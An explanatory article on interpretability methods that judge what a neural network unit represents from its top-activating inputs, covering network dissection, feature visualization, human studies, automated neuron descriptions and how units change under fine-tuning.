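# Top-activating inputs as evidence of what a neural network unit represents, before and after fine-tuning

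## Units, activations and fine-tuning

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small components called units, and each unit outputs a number, its activation, that depends on the input. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each unit responds to. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers commonly run a large collection of inputs through the network, select the few that produce the unit's highest activations, and look for what these top-activating inputs have in common. If nearly all of them are pictures of dogs, the unit seems to detect dogs.

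Developers often train a base model on broad data and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task or dataset. Comparing a unit's top-activating inputs before and after fine-tuning shows whether they have changed. A unit whose top inputs showed dogs before fine-tuning may still respond most strongly to dogs afterward, or to something else. Test scores cannot show this, since they measure only the network's outputs.

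### What counts as a unit

In the simplest kind of network, a unit takes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and passes it through a fixed function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which three units have activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit in the next layer weights them by 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The fixed function here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is also 0.666. A neighbouring unit with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero. Training changes the weights, but activations vary with the input even when the weights are fixed.

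A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, applies the same small set of weights (a filter) at every position of the image. The output is a grid of numbers that maps where the filter's pattern occurs. The filter and its map together make up a channel, which counts as one unit, though Feucht and Bau note that some researchers reserve "neuron" for a single position in the map. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write the activation as $a_u(x,p)$, the output of unit *u* for image *x* at position *p*.

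Ranking whole images requires one number per image, commonly the largest value in the unit's activation map. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) did this for a layer of 256 filters, each with a 6 × 6 map, and so described each image by 256 numbers. A single position in a deep layer can still cover most of the image. In the network used in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), one position covered 195 × 195 pixels of a 227 × 227 input. An activation located on a dog may therefore also depend on much of the background.

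Recurrent networks process text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and pass a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each token to the next. Each entry in that list is a unit, and it takes a new activation at every token. *TX-Ray* (Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein, 2020) studied an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and discards, with 1,500 units. The activation of an LSTM unit lies between −1 and 1, and either extreme may carry information, but a list of the highest activations covers only the upper end. *TX-Ray* records the unit with the largest activation for each token, so it misses strongly negative values.

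Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. Attention first brings in information from other positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the MLP neurons. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 3,072 of these neurons in each of its 12 layers. A neuron's incoming weights determine when it is active, and its outgoing weights determine what it then adds to the vector. Many newer models compute each activation as a product of two terms, so large activations can be positive or negative. Because a neuron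 has a separate activation at each position in a text, a "top-activating input" for an MLP neuron is a token with the words around it.

Some studies examine learned features instead of neurons. A second model breaks down a layer's activations into components, and each component is a learned feature. Like a neuron, a learned feature has an activation for every input, so the concepts below apply to both.

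### A unit that seems to detect dogs

According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), unit 15 of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet detects white dogs. AlexNet is a convolutional network design from 2012, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs of objects. Such a claim requires a concept and a set of images to search. A claim that also covers what the unit does in the network, as well as what it responds to, requires an experiment too.

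A concept is a property that people can recognise in inputs, such as "dog", "plural noun" or "negative sentiment". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a unit and a concept as two lists of numbers over the same inputs. The first list contains the unit's activation on each input, and the second contains the concept's presence, for instance 1 where there is a dog and 0 where there is none. Calling the unit a dog detector means claiming that the two lists agree, and researchers score this agreement in many ways.

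A unit can represent a concept that the network was never taught. Bau and colleagues examined a network that had learned to name scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar", without any labels for airplanes, and found a unit that responded to airplanes. On a different dataset, a simple threshold on that unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

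Choosing the right word for a concept takes judgement. In *Network Dissection* (2017), human annotators described one unit as a window detector, while the automatic procedure matched it to "chequered". Another unit responded to both horses and dogs.

A unit's top-activating inputs depend on the probe dataset, the collection in which researchers search for them. This can be the network's own training or validation data, or a set labelled for the purpose. If it contains no horses, the list for a unit that responds to horses and dogs will show only dogs. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of interpretability methods, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) write that every method that relies on a dataset is limited by the diversity of its examples. Researchers comparing a unit before and after fine-tuning therefore have to run the same probe dataset through both models, or a difference between the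 lists may come from the data. They should also check a label on inputs other than those that suggested it, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends.

Ablation means switching a unit off, or fixing its value, and seeing what changes in the output. Räuker and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image classifier that detects dogs. If it does so reliably, and no other neuron does, then the classifier should get worse at recognizing dogs without it. Bau and colleagues ran ablations of this kind on their scene network. They set the output of chosen units to zero, without retraining or changing anything else, and measured accuracy for each type of scene. When they removed 4 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy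 over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which fits the network's loss of accuracy on ski resorts.

Ablation can also show that a unit matters without indicating what concept it represents. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off the same three neurons in base and instruction-tuned variants of Qwen2.5, a large language model from Alibaba, raised perplexity from single digits to tens of thousands. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model this damaged would fail on text about dogs as well as on every other subject, so the failure doesn't show that the neurons represent dogs.

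### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training is the first round of training, on a large dataset. Agrawal and colleagues describe its purpose as supplying starting values for the network's weights. Fine-tuning continues training from those values on a smaller dataset.

Girshick and colleagues describe a method for fine-tuning image networks. They took a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and adapted it to object detection by replacing its last layer. The new layer had random weights and 21 outputs, for twenty kinds of object plus background. They then resumed training at a tenth of the original learning rate, so that the new examples would not erase what the network had already learned. Agrawal and colleagues later measured the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning on the same task. A network trained only on the task's 13,000 or so labelled boxes scored 40.7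 out of 100. A pre-trained network scored 45.5 without fine-tuning and 54.1 with it.

For language models, the first round of training is usually predicting the next token in a large body of text. The second round varies. Rethmeier and colleagues pre-trained their LSTM on Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned it on film reviews. Developers of chat assistants fine-tune them on example instructions with good answers, which is called instruction tuning.

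Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so unit 15 before fine-tuning and unit 15 after it are the same component and can be compared by number. Units in two networks with different random starting weights cannot be matched this way. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their connections does not change what the network computes. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) therefore matched neurons across five GPT-2 Small models by correlating their activations over 5 million tokens.

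A unit can respond to different things after fine-tuning, despite its shared history with the original unit. Training reduces the error on the new task, and that error ordinarily doesn't depend on whether a unit still responds to dogs. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports such changes in the ImageNet network after it was fine-tuned to recognise scenes. Unit 15 went from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls, with "white" and "crystalline" as its best-matching labels along the way. Two other dog units ended up responding to horses and to cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they show that such changes happen but not how often.

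Recent work on transformers has found a fair amount of continuity between base and fine-tuned models, using measures other than top-activating inputs. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons in instruction-tuned models whose activations predict that the model will hallucinate, that is, state falsehoods as fact. The same neurons also predicted hallucination in the base models, and instruction tuning had barely changed their weights. However, the size of their activations had shifted so much that the researchers could not rely on the old cut-off value. *CRANE* (2026) identified neurons that mattered for a particular language in the base version of Meta's Llama 2. Switching off the neurons at the same positions in the chat version still harmed performance in that language. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared which neurons are active, and how often, and found that fine-tuning for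 translation reduces the overlap with the base model moderately but systematically. A neuron could appear stable on all of these measures and still have different top-activating inputs after fine-tuning.

### Where the idea comes from

Characterising a unit by what excites it most is a practice that comes from neuroscience and is older than deep learning. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) placed electrodes beside single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and shone patterns of light into their eyes. They recorded from several hundred cells, which they called units, and based their findings on 45 that they had watched for two to nine hours each. One cell fired strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light, but did not respond to a horizontal slit or to a large spot covering the whole area to which it was sensitive. When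 a cell responded too weakly for small spots to map its field, Hubel and Wiesel varied the size, shape and orientation of the light until they got a clear response. They were searching by hand for a top-activating input, and they also learned much from the stimuli that failed.

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) brought the idea to deep networks and drew the comparison with neuroscience themselves, including its limitations. They wrote that a pattern that excites a unit maximally "could be a good first-order representation" of what the unit does. (Rethmeier and colleagues, who applied the approach to text, quote "representation" as "abstraction".) The simplest way to find such a pattern was to search the training or test set for the inputs with the highest activation, but this left open how many to keep and how to work out what they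 had in common. Erhan and colleagues preferred to construct an input by starting from random pixels and adjusting them step by step to raise the activation. For small images, most random starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they used patches of 20 × 20 pixels instead of 12 × 12, the search no longer converged on a single pattern, which they attributed to the greater complexity of the images. They also hoped to use such tools to compare features after supervised training, to see what the earlier unsupervised training had contributed.

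Researchers now routinely compare a unit's top-activating inputs before and after fine-tuning, which raises three questions. The first is what these inputs show about the unit. Agrawal and colleagues objected that ten cats at the top of the list leave open how the unit responds to other cats. The second is what happens to the list when training continues on a new task. The third is how far a list, or a change in one, is evidence of what the unit represents and what it contributes to the network's output.

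## How top-activating inputs are found and named

To find a unit's top-activating inputs, researchers rank the inputs in a probe dataset by the unit's activation and keep the highest *k*. They then use those inputs to name the unit. Both steps involve choices, so two people can end up with different lists or different names for the same unit.

### Retrieving the inputs

The size and contents of the probe dataset both affect the list. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) took photographs from the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) searched about half of the training set, some 600,000 images. Nine images are the top 0.018% of the smaller collection and the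 top 0.0015% of the larger one, so a list from the larger one will usually show images that activate the unit more strongly.

A single pass through the network gives the activations of all units for one input. Kádár and colleagues described the procedure for text, which they called "top K contexts", in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016). They fed photo captions word by word through a recurrent network and stored the activations in a matrix with one row per unit and one column per token. They then ranked the tokens for each unit by sorting its row, and showed each token with the words before it.

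Kádár and colleagues ranked single tokens, so they had one number for each item on the list. For whole images or longer texts, researchers usually take the maximum or the mean over the *P* positions in the input:

$$s_{\max}(x)=\max_p a_u(x,p) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{mean}}(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} a_u(x,p)$$

Suppose a unit's activation map has nine positions. For a photograph with a small dog in one corner, the unit outputs 9 at one position and 0 at the other eight. For a close-up of a shaggy carpet, it outputs 3 everywhere. The dog ranks first if images are sorted by maximum activation (9 to 3), but the carpet ranks first if they are sorted by mean activation (3 to 1). Someone might call this a dog unit after seeing the first ranking, or a unit for furry textures after seeing the second.

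Both scores are in common use. Zimmermann and colleagues took the mean over the map in their 2021 experiment. For text, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues took the maximum in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), because they considered it reasonable for a unit to respond to a single token and ignore the rest. The LessWrong post *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* used the mean over fragments of 64 tokens. Under this score, a fragment with an activation of 32 on one token and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.5, so it ranks below a fragment with an activation of 1 on every token.

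The next choice is *k*, the number of inputs to list. Published lists are usually short, typically nine images or twenty pieces of text. If a unit is rarely active, even a short list can include inputs that don't activate it. For example, if a ReLU unit is above zero on only six inputs, all the others tie at zero, so the choice of a seventh is arbitrary.

Each item also needs a mark showing where the activation was high. For images, researchers enlarge the activation map to the photograph's size and highlight the strongest area. For text, they highlight the token with the highest activation, though that token can be misleading on its own. One unit in the caption network had the top contexts "several bunches of", "with lots of" and "the end of". Its activation peaked on "of", but it was among the best predictors of the noun after a preposition. Kádár and colleagues inferred that the unit carries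 its value to the next word. Another unit responded modestly to "broccoli" and peaked at "potatoes" later in the same caption, because it was most active for a second food item.

Near-duplicates can fill a list without adding information. The contexts printed for one unit in the caption network are "tomatoes on a", "food on a", "broccoli on a" and, twice, "vegetables on a". Another unit's list has both "a dog sticking its head" and "a dog sticking his head". Web text has the same problem on a larger scale, since licence notices and news agency reports appear on many pages. A list made up of twenty copies of one notice shows only one example, however consistent it looks. Researchers can drop items that share most of their words, or images that are nearly identical, and move the next items up. They need to choose the similarity cut-off carefully, because a unit that responds to one exact phrase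 should have a repetitive list.

For a unit with negative activations, researchers need two lists of inputs, one from each end of the ranking. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described a unit in a recurrent language model trained on product reviews. The unit tended to have high values in favourable reviews and low values in unfavourable ones. A list of only its highest activations would show praise, so the unit could be mistaken for one that does not respond to complaints. Ranking by absolute value would not help, because it would mix praise and complaints. A ReLU unit has no negative activations, so researchers can make a second list only by ranking inputs by the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU.

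Kádár and colleagues used these lists to compare two parts of the caption network, one that learned to predict the next word and one that learned to predict what the photograph showed. In the photograph part, one unit's top twenty contexts were all about home electronics, such as phones, remotes and camera parts. In the next-word part, a unit responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing", which combines a topic with a grammatical pattern. These examples are hand-picked. To test the difference across all units, they measured how closely activations were associated with words and with grammatical roles, and found that the next-word part was more closely tied to grammar.

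### Synthesising an input instead

The alternative that Erhan and colleagues preferred is to construct an input that excites the unit. Feucht and Bau write its objective as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \,:\, \|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of the unit, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed, and $x$ is the image. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without it, the activation could often be raised simply by making every pixel more extreme. At each step of the search, the computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and rescales the image to size $\rho$.

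For networks trained on photographs, this basic version tends to produce noisy patterns in which people recognise nothing. In 2017, Olah and colleagues published a refined method, known as feature visualization, that produces images with recognisable textures and object parts. One of its refinements is to shift and rotate the image at random during the search, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after small changes.

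Synthetic images could separate things that nearly always occur together in photographs, such as dog eyes and dog faces. A list of photographs may not show which of the two a unit responds to, whereas a synthetic image might contain only eyes. Synthesis also needs no probe dataset. However, the constraints that make the images legible may also affect what they show, and the settings need tuning for each network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) and found that earlier researchers had mostly tuned the method for just one, GoogLeNet, and that there was no generally accepted version for vision transformers.

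### Can people predict a unit from its list?

If a list shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied the list should be able to predict the unit's activation on new inputs. Borowski and colleagues tested this with channels of GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), a 2014 image classifier. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that barely activated it. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking, and had to choose the one with the high activation. Guessing would be right half the time.

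In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with natural photographs as reference images and 82% of the time with synthetic ones. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. Participants were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and their correct answers were on average 3.7 seconds faster.

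A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. Accuracy was 73% with one highly activating photograph and 91% with nine photographs from each end of the ranking, compared with about 65% and 72% for synthetic images. Showing more images helped, and so did including the low end of the ranking, which is another reason to keep two lists. Laypeople did about as well as experts. In the first experiment, channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

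Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by taking both new photographs from the extremes of activation, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of how well people understand a channel in general.

Someone who can recognise another strongly activating image may still not know which part of it matters. In a 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with 323 crowd workers, plus two of the researchers as an expert comparison. Each trial started with a photograph that strongly activated a channel. The researchers made two copies and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each, in one copy where this lowered the activation most and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Crowd workers with no reference images scored 60%, perhaps because people can guess that covering the main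 object lowers the activation more than covering the background. Synthetic images raised the score to 67%, and photographs and the other kinds of reference image raised it to 66 to 67%. No kind of reference image helped very much, and synthetic images did not show their supposed advantage of isolating the cause of an activation, even though the task was designed to reveal it.

The 2023 study extended the original task to nine networks and 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses. Zimmermann and colleagues found that photographs were more useful than synthetic images for every network, with accuracies of around 80%. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

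Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme points in the ranking, beginning with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Even this small change caused a steep drop in accuracy, and with synthetic images people were close to guessing. The task would have been unfair if the references and the new photographs belonged to separate clusters of activations, but when the researchers checked, they found a single smooth distribution. People had learned to recognise the most extreme images but had learned much less about what the unit does at slightly lower activations.

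Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that even the accuracies on the easy task were partly due to the way the task was set up. They repeated it for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These give almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, because they could still use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the answers. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, at 83% to 80%. But ViT-B/32's score was about 27 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50's was about 23 points above.

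Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. In one, people clicked where they expected a high activation in a new photograph. In the other, they described in their own words what the unit represented. The units were learned features, rather than neurons, from six vision transformers, and participants saw nine photographs with heat maps as well as a synthetic image. On a scale where 50 means clicking on a spot with average activation, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, which was trained without labels. People's descriptions also agreed least for DINOv2, yet participants were more confident about its features than about any other model's, so people may misread a list that feels easy to interpret.

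Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. One alternative is to compute how clear a list would look to people. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures of how clear a unit's example images are and how many concepts they seem to mix. In its user studies, the computed measures often did better than the human participants on the same tasks.

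### Naming a unit by overlap with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* names units by calculation instead of having a person examine their top-activating inputs. The calculation requires images in which people have already marked where each concept appears. Its dataset, Broden, has labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 kinds of object part, 468 scenes, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

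The procedure first collects a unit's activations at every position in every image and sets a threshold $T_u$ that only the top 0.5% exceed:

$$P(a_u > T_u) = 0.005$$

It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between the original positions by interpolation. Pixels at or above the threshold count as active. For image $x$, call the set of active pixels $M_u(x)$ and the set of pixels with concept $c$, such as "dog", $L_c(x)$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets, with both counts summed over the dataset:

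$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit has 400 active pixels in the whole dataset, 500 pixels show dogs, and 180 pixels are in both groups. The union is 400 + 500 − 180 = 720 pixels, so the IoU is 180/720 = 0.25. A perfect match would score 1. Here, 45% of the active pixels show dogs and 36% of the dog pixels are active. Active pixels that don't show dogs and dog pixels that aren't active both lower the IoU.

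Summing before dividing gives large regions more weight. Suppose the same pixels come from two images. The first has 100 active pixels and 100 dog pixels, of which 90 are shared, for an IoU of 90/110, or 0.82. The second has 300 active pixels and 400 dog pixels, again with 90 shared, for an IoU of 90/610, or 0.15. The average of the two is 0.48, but the score for the dataset is still 0.25, because the second image contributes 610 of the 720 pixels in the union.

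*Network Dissection* calls a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and labels it with the highest-scoring concept. This cut-off is stricter than it seems, because only about 0.5% of pixels count as active, which limits how high the score can go. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and every active pixel falls inside it, the IoU is only about 0.5/5 = 0.1. A concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels could not reach 0.04. (The real limits differ somewhat, since the sums leave out images without labels of the relevant category.) Scores for a common colour and a rare object are therefore hard to compare. Changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors found, although *Network Dissection* reports that the ranking of networks stayed the same.

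To check the labels, crowd workers looked at 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covered units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The automatic labels can only come from Broden, which has few words for the simple patterns that early layers respond to.

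This kind of scoring produced the labels for unit 15, which changed from dogs to waterfalls when the network learned scenes. In their later work on scene networks, Bau and colleagues raised the share of active positions to 1% and, as Feucht and Bau explain, used a second network instead of human annotators to mark the concepts. This method works on unlabelled images, but the second network's mistakes become part of the score.

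### Naming a neuron with a language model

A language model can describe a unit in free text, without a fixed list of concepts. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and used the 20 with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4, the explainer, received texts with the activation of each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, received only this description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. If the description is good, the predictions should rise and fall with the real activations.

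The usual score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s$ and the real ones $a$:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s,a)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a}$$

The correlation between simulated and actual activations is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. The simulated activations can be on any scale, since only their pattern affects the correlation. In *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, GPT-4 wrote its description from five of the top 20 fragments. GPT-3.5 then simulated the activations on five other top fragments and five random ones, and the score was the correlation across all ten. Random fragments alone would be a poor test, because most neurons are rarely active and might not activate on any of them.

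EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that this score is too lenient towards broad descriptions. Its example is a learned feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the description is just "the word 'stop'", and the test has 100 tokens in which "stop" appears five times, always after "don't", the simulator's predictions are perfect and the correlation is 1. If five of the other tokens are also "stop", as in "bus stop", the simulator predicts activity on ten tokens when only five are active, and the correlation drops to 0.69. Few such cases appear in top fragments, which are chosen because they activate the feature, or in random fragments, where they appear only by chance. The researchers at OpenAI had run into the problem themselves, and their paper credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

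Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which measures what happens to the network's output when simulated activations take the place of the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x))\big]}$$

$m(x)$ is the network's normal prediction for each next token in text $x$. The numerator replaces neuron $n$'s activations with the simulated ones, and the denominator replaces them with their mean, $\mu$. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the tokens. The result is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the mean. The researchers mostly relied on the correlation instead, because this test takes a lot of computation and the two scores agreed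 reasonably well.

Most of the descriptions were poor. In a shorter account under the same title, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger networks. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Part of the difficulty is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short sentence can describe.

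A description can score high and still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions in two ways. It checked whether a neuron is active on all the texts that refer to the described concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the network handles that concept. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the paper found that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

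### What newer systems changed

The basic method is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, bases its standard example of automated description on the steps of Bills and colleagues. Most changes to the method concern scoring, the choice of inputs and the kind of evidence the explainer receives.

Researchers now often replace simulation with scores that take less computation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines two of them. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which texts in a set activate the unit. In fuzzing, it does the same for single tokens within texts that are known to activate the unit. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Detection needs only one prediction per text, but it doesn't test whether the description identifies the right token. The paper's main claim is that choices in the procedure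 account for most of the variation in scores, so a difference between two units' scores may have little to do with the units.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026) returns to human judges with a wider range of inputs. It tests descriptions on 180 inputs per neuron, with three crowd workers judging each input, for about $2.20 per description. The expected error in the estimated correlation was still around 20 to 25%, depending on how the judgments were combined.

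Some systems create new inputs to test their descriptions. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, lets a language model study a unit in an image network. The model can look up the top-activating images, generate new ones from a written prompt, edit them and check how the activation changes. If the top-activating images are full of dogs on grass, it can generate a dog indoors. MAIA was also tested on artificial neurons built so that their correct description was known. Human judges clearly preferred its descriptions of these neurons to those of an earlier single-step system, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people.

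In SASC (Summarize and Score), a similar method for text, a language model summarises the phrases with the highest activations and writes new text to match its summary. The score is the difference in activation between this text and unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions in a test where the right answers were known, and about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the phrases it could search. Atkinson and Feucht caution that the phrases came from the same dataset as the answers, which may have made the test too easy.

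All these methods describe the inputs that activate a unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also described units by their effect on the output, in two ways. The first, VocabProj, needs no input text at all. Each unit has a vector $\mathbf{v}_f$ that it adds to the model's internal state when it is active. Multiplying this vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into predictions gives one number for each token in the vocabulary:

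$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

VocabProj applies LayerNorm, the model's final rescaling step, to the unit's output vector and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to give each token a score. The unit makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely and suppresses the lowest-scoring ones. A language model turns the top and bottom 50 tokens into a description. A second method, TokenChange, runs 32 short random texts through the model, fixes the unit at a high value and records which tokens' scores change most on average. TokenChange measures the effect of an intervention, whereas VocabProj ignores anything that later layers do with the unit's output.

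The input test compared these descriptions with ones based on top-activating inputs. A language model used each description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, descriptions from top-activating inputs passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. The test is lenient, since a description passes even when the difference is tiny.

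In the output test, a language model was given three sets of text, each produced while the researchers amplified a different unit, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of learned features in Google's Gemma 2, descriptions from top-activating inputs scored 49.2%, VocabProj 56.5% and TokenChange 54.9%. Combining evidence from inputs and outputs usually gave the best results on both tests.

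A description based on a unit's top-activating inputs can differ from one based on its effect on the output. For example, one learned feature activates most strongly on sentences about business and competition, but it makes words to do with war more likely. Together, these observations suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have revealed alone. Fine-tuning could therefore change a unit's effect on the output without changing its list of top-activating inputs, or the reverse.

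Output-based descriptions can also help when no known input activates a learned feature. Some features in Gemma 2 had seemed "dead" for this reason, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues used descriptions of the features' effects on the output to find inputs that activated some of them.

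## What top-activating inputs leave out

A person who sees nine photographs of dogs at the top of a unit's ranking and concludes that the unit represents dogs relies on four premises:

1. The top-activating inputs share one property, such as showing a dog.
2. The probe dataset represents the inputs that the network meets in use.
3. Weaker activations follow the same rule as the strongest ones.
4. The unit stays quiet when the property is absent.

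The list is direct evidence only for the first premise. The other three are about inputs that are not on the list: those from other datasets, those further down the ranking, and those without dogs. Researchers have tested all four premises and found that each one fails for some units.

### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, so its top-activating inputs may have nothing in common. According to *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), Mu and Andreas found that 31% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts even at their highest activations.

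A mixed list can still be useful if researchers sort it into groups. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, group inputs by how they excite the unit. Each unit in the previous layer contributes its activation times a weight. For an input $\ell$, the list of contributions is

$$\mathbf{c}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{W}_u \odot \mathbf{q}^{(\ell)}$$

where $\mathbf{q}^{(\ell)}$ contains the previous layer's activations, $\mathbf{W}_u$ contains the weights into unit *u*, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

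Suppose three units feed into *u*. They respond to fur, varnished wood and bright light, and their connections to *u* have weights of 2, 2 and 1. A photograph of a dog gives them activations of 3, 0 and 1, so they contribute 6, 0 and 1. A photograph of a violin gives them activations of 0, 3 and 1, so they contribute 0, 6 and 1. Both photographs total 7 and tie in the ranking, but they excite *u* largely through different connections.

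DUNE finds the *k* image positions with the highest activations and scales their contribution lists to the same length, so that only the pattern matters. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups lists that lie close together, sets the number of groups from the data, and leaves out ambiguous points. DUNE replaces the unit with one subunit per group. If a connection matters clearly more to some groups than to the rest, their subunits receive its whole weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally. In the example, the dog subunit gets the fur connection and half of the light connection, while the violin subunit gets the wood connection and the other half. On the dog photograph, the two subunits output 6.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 7, so the rest of the network is unaffected.

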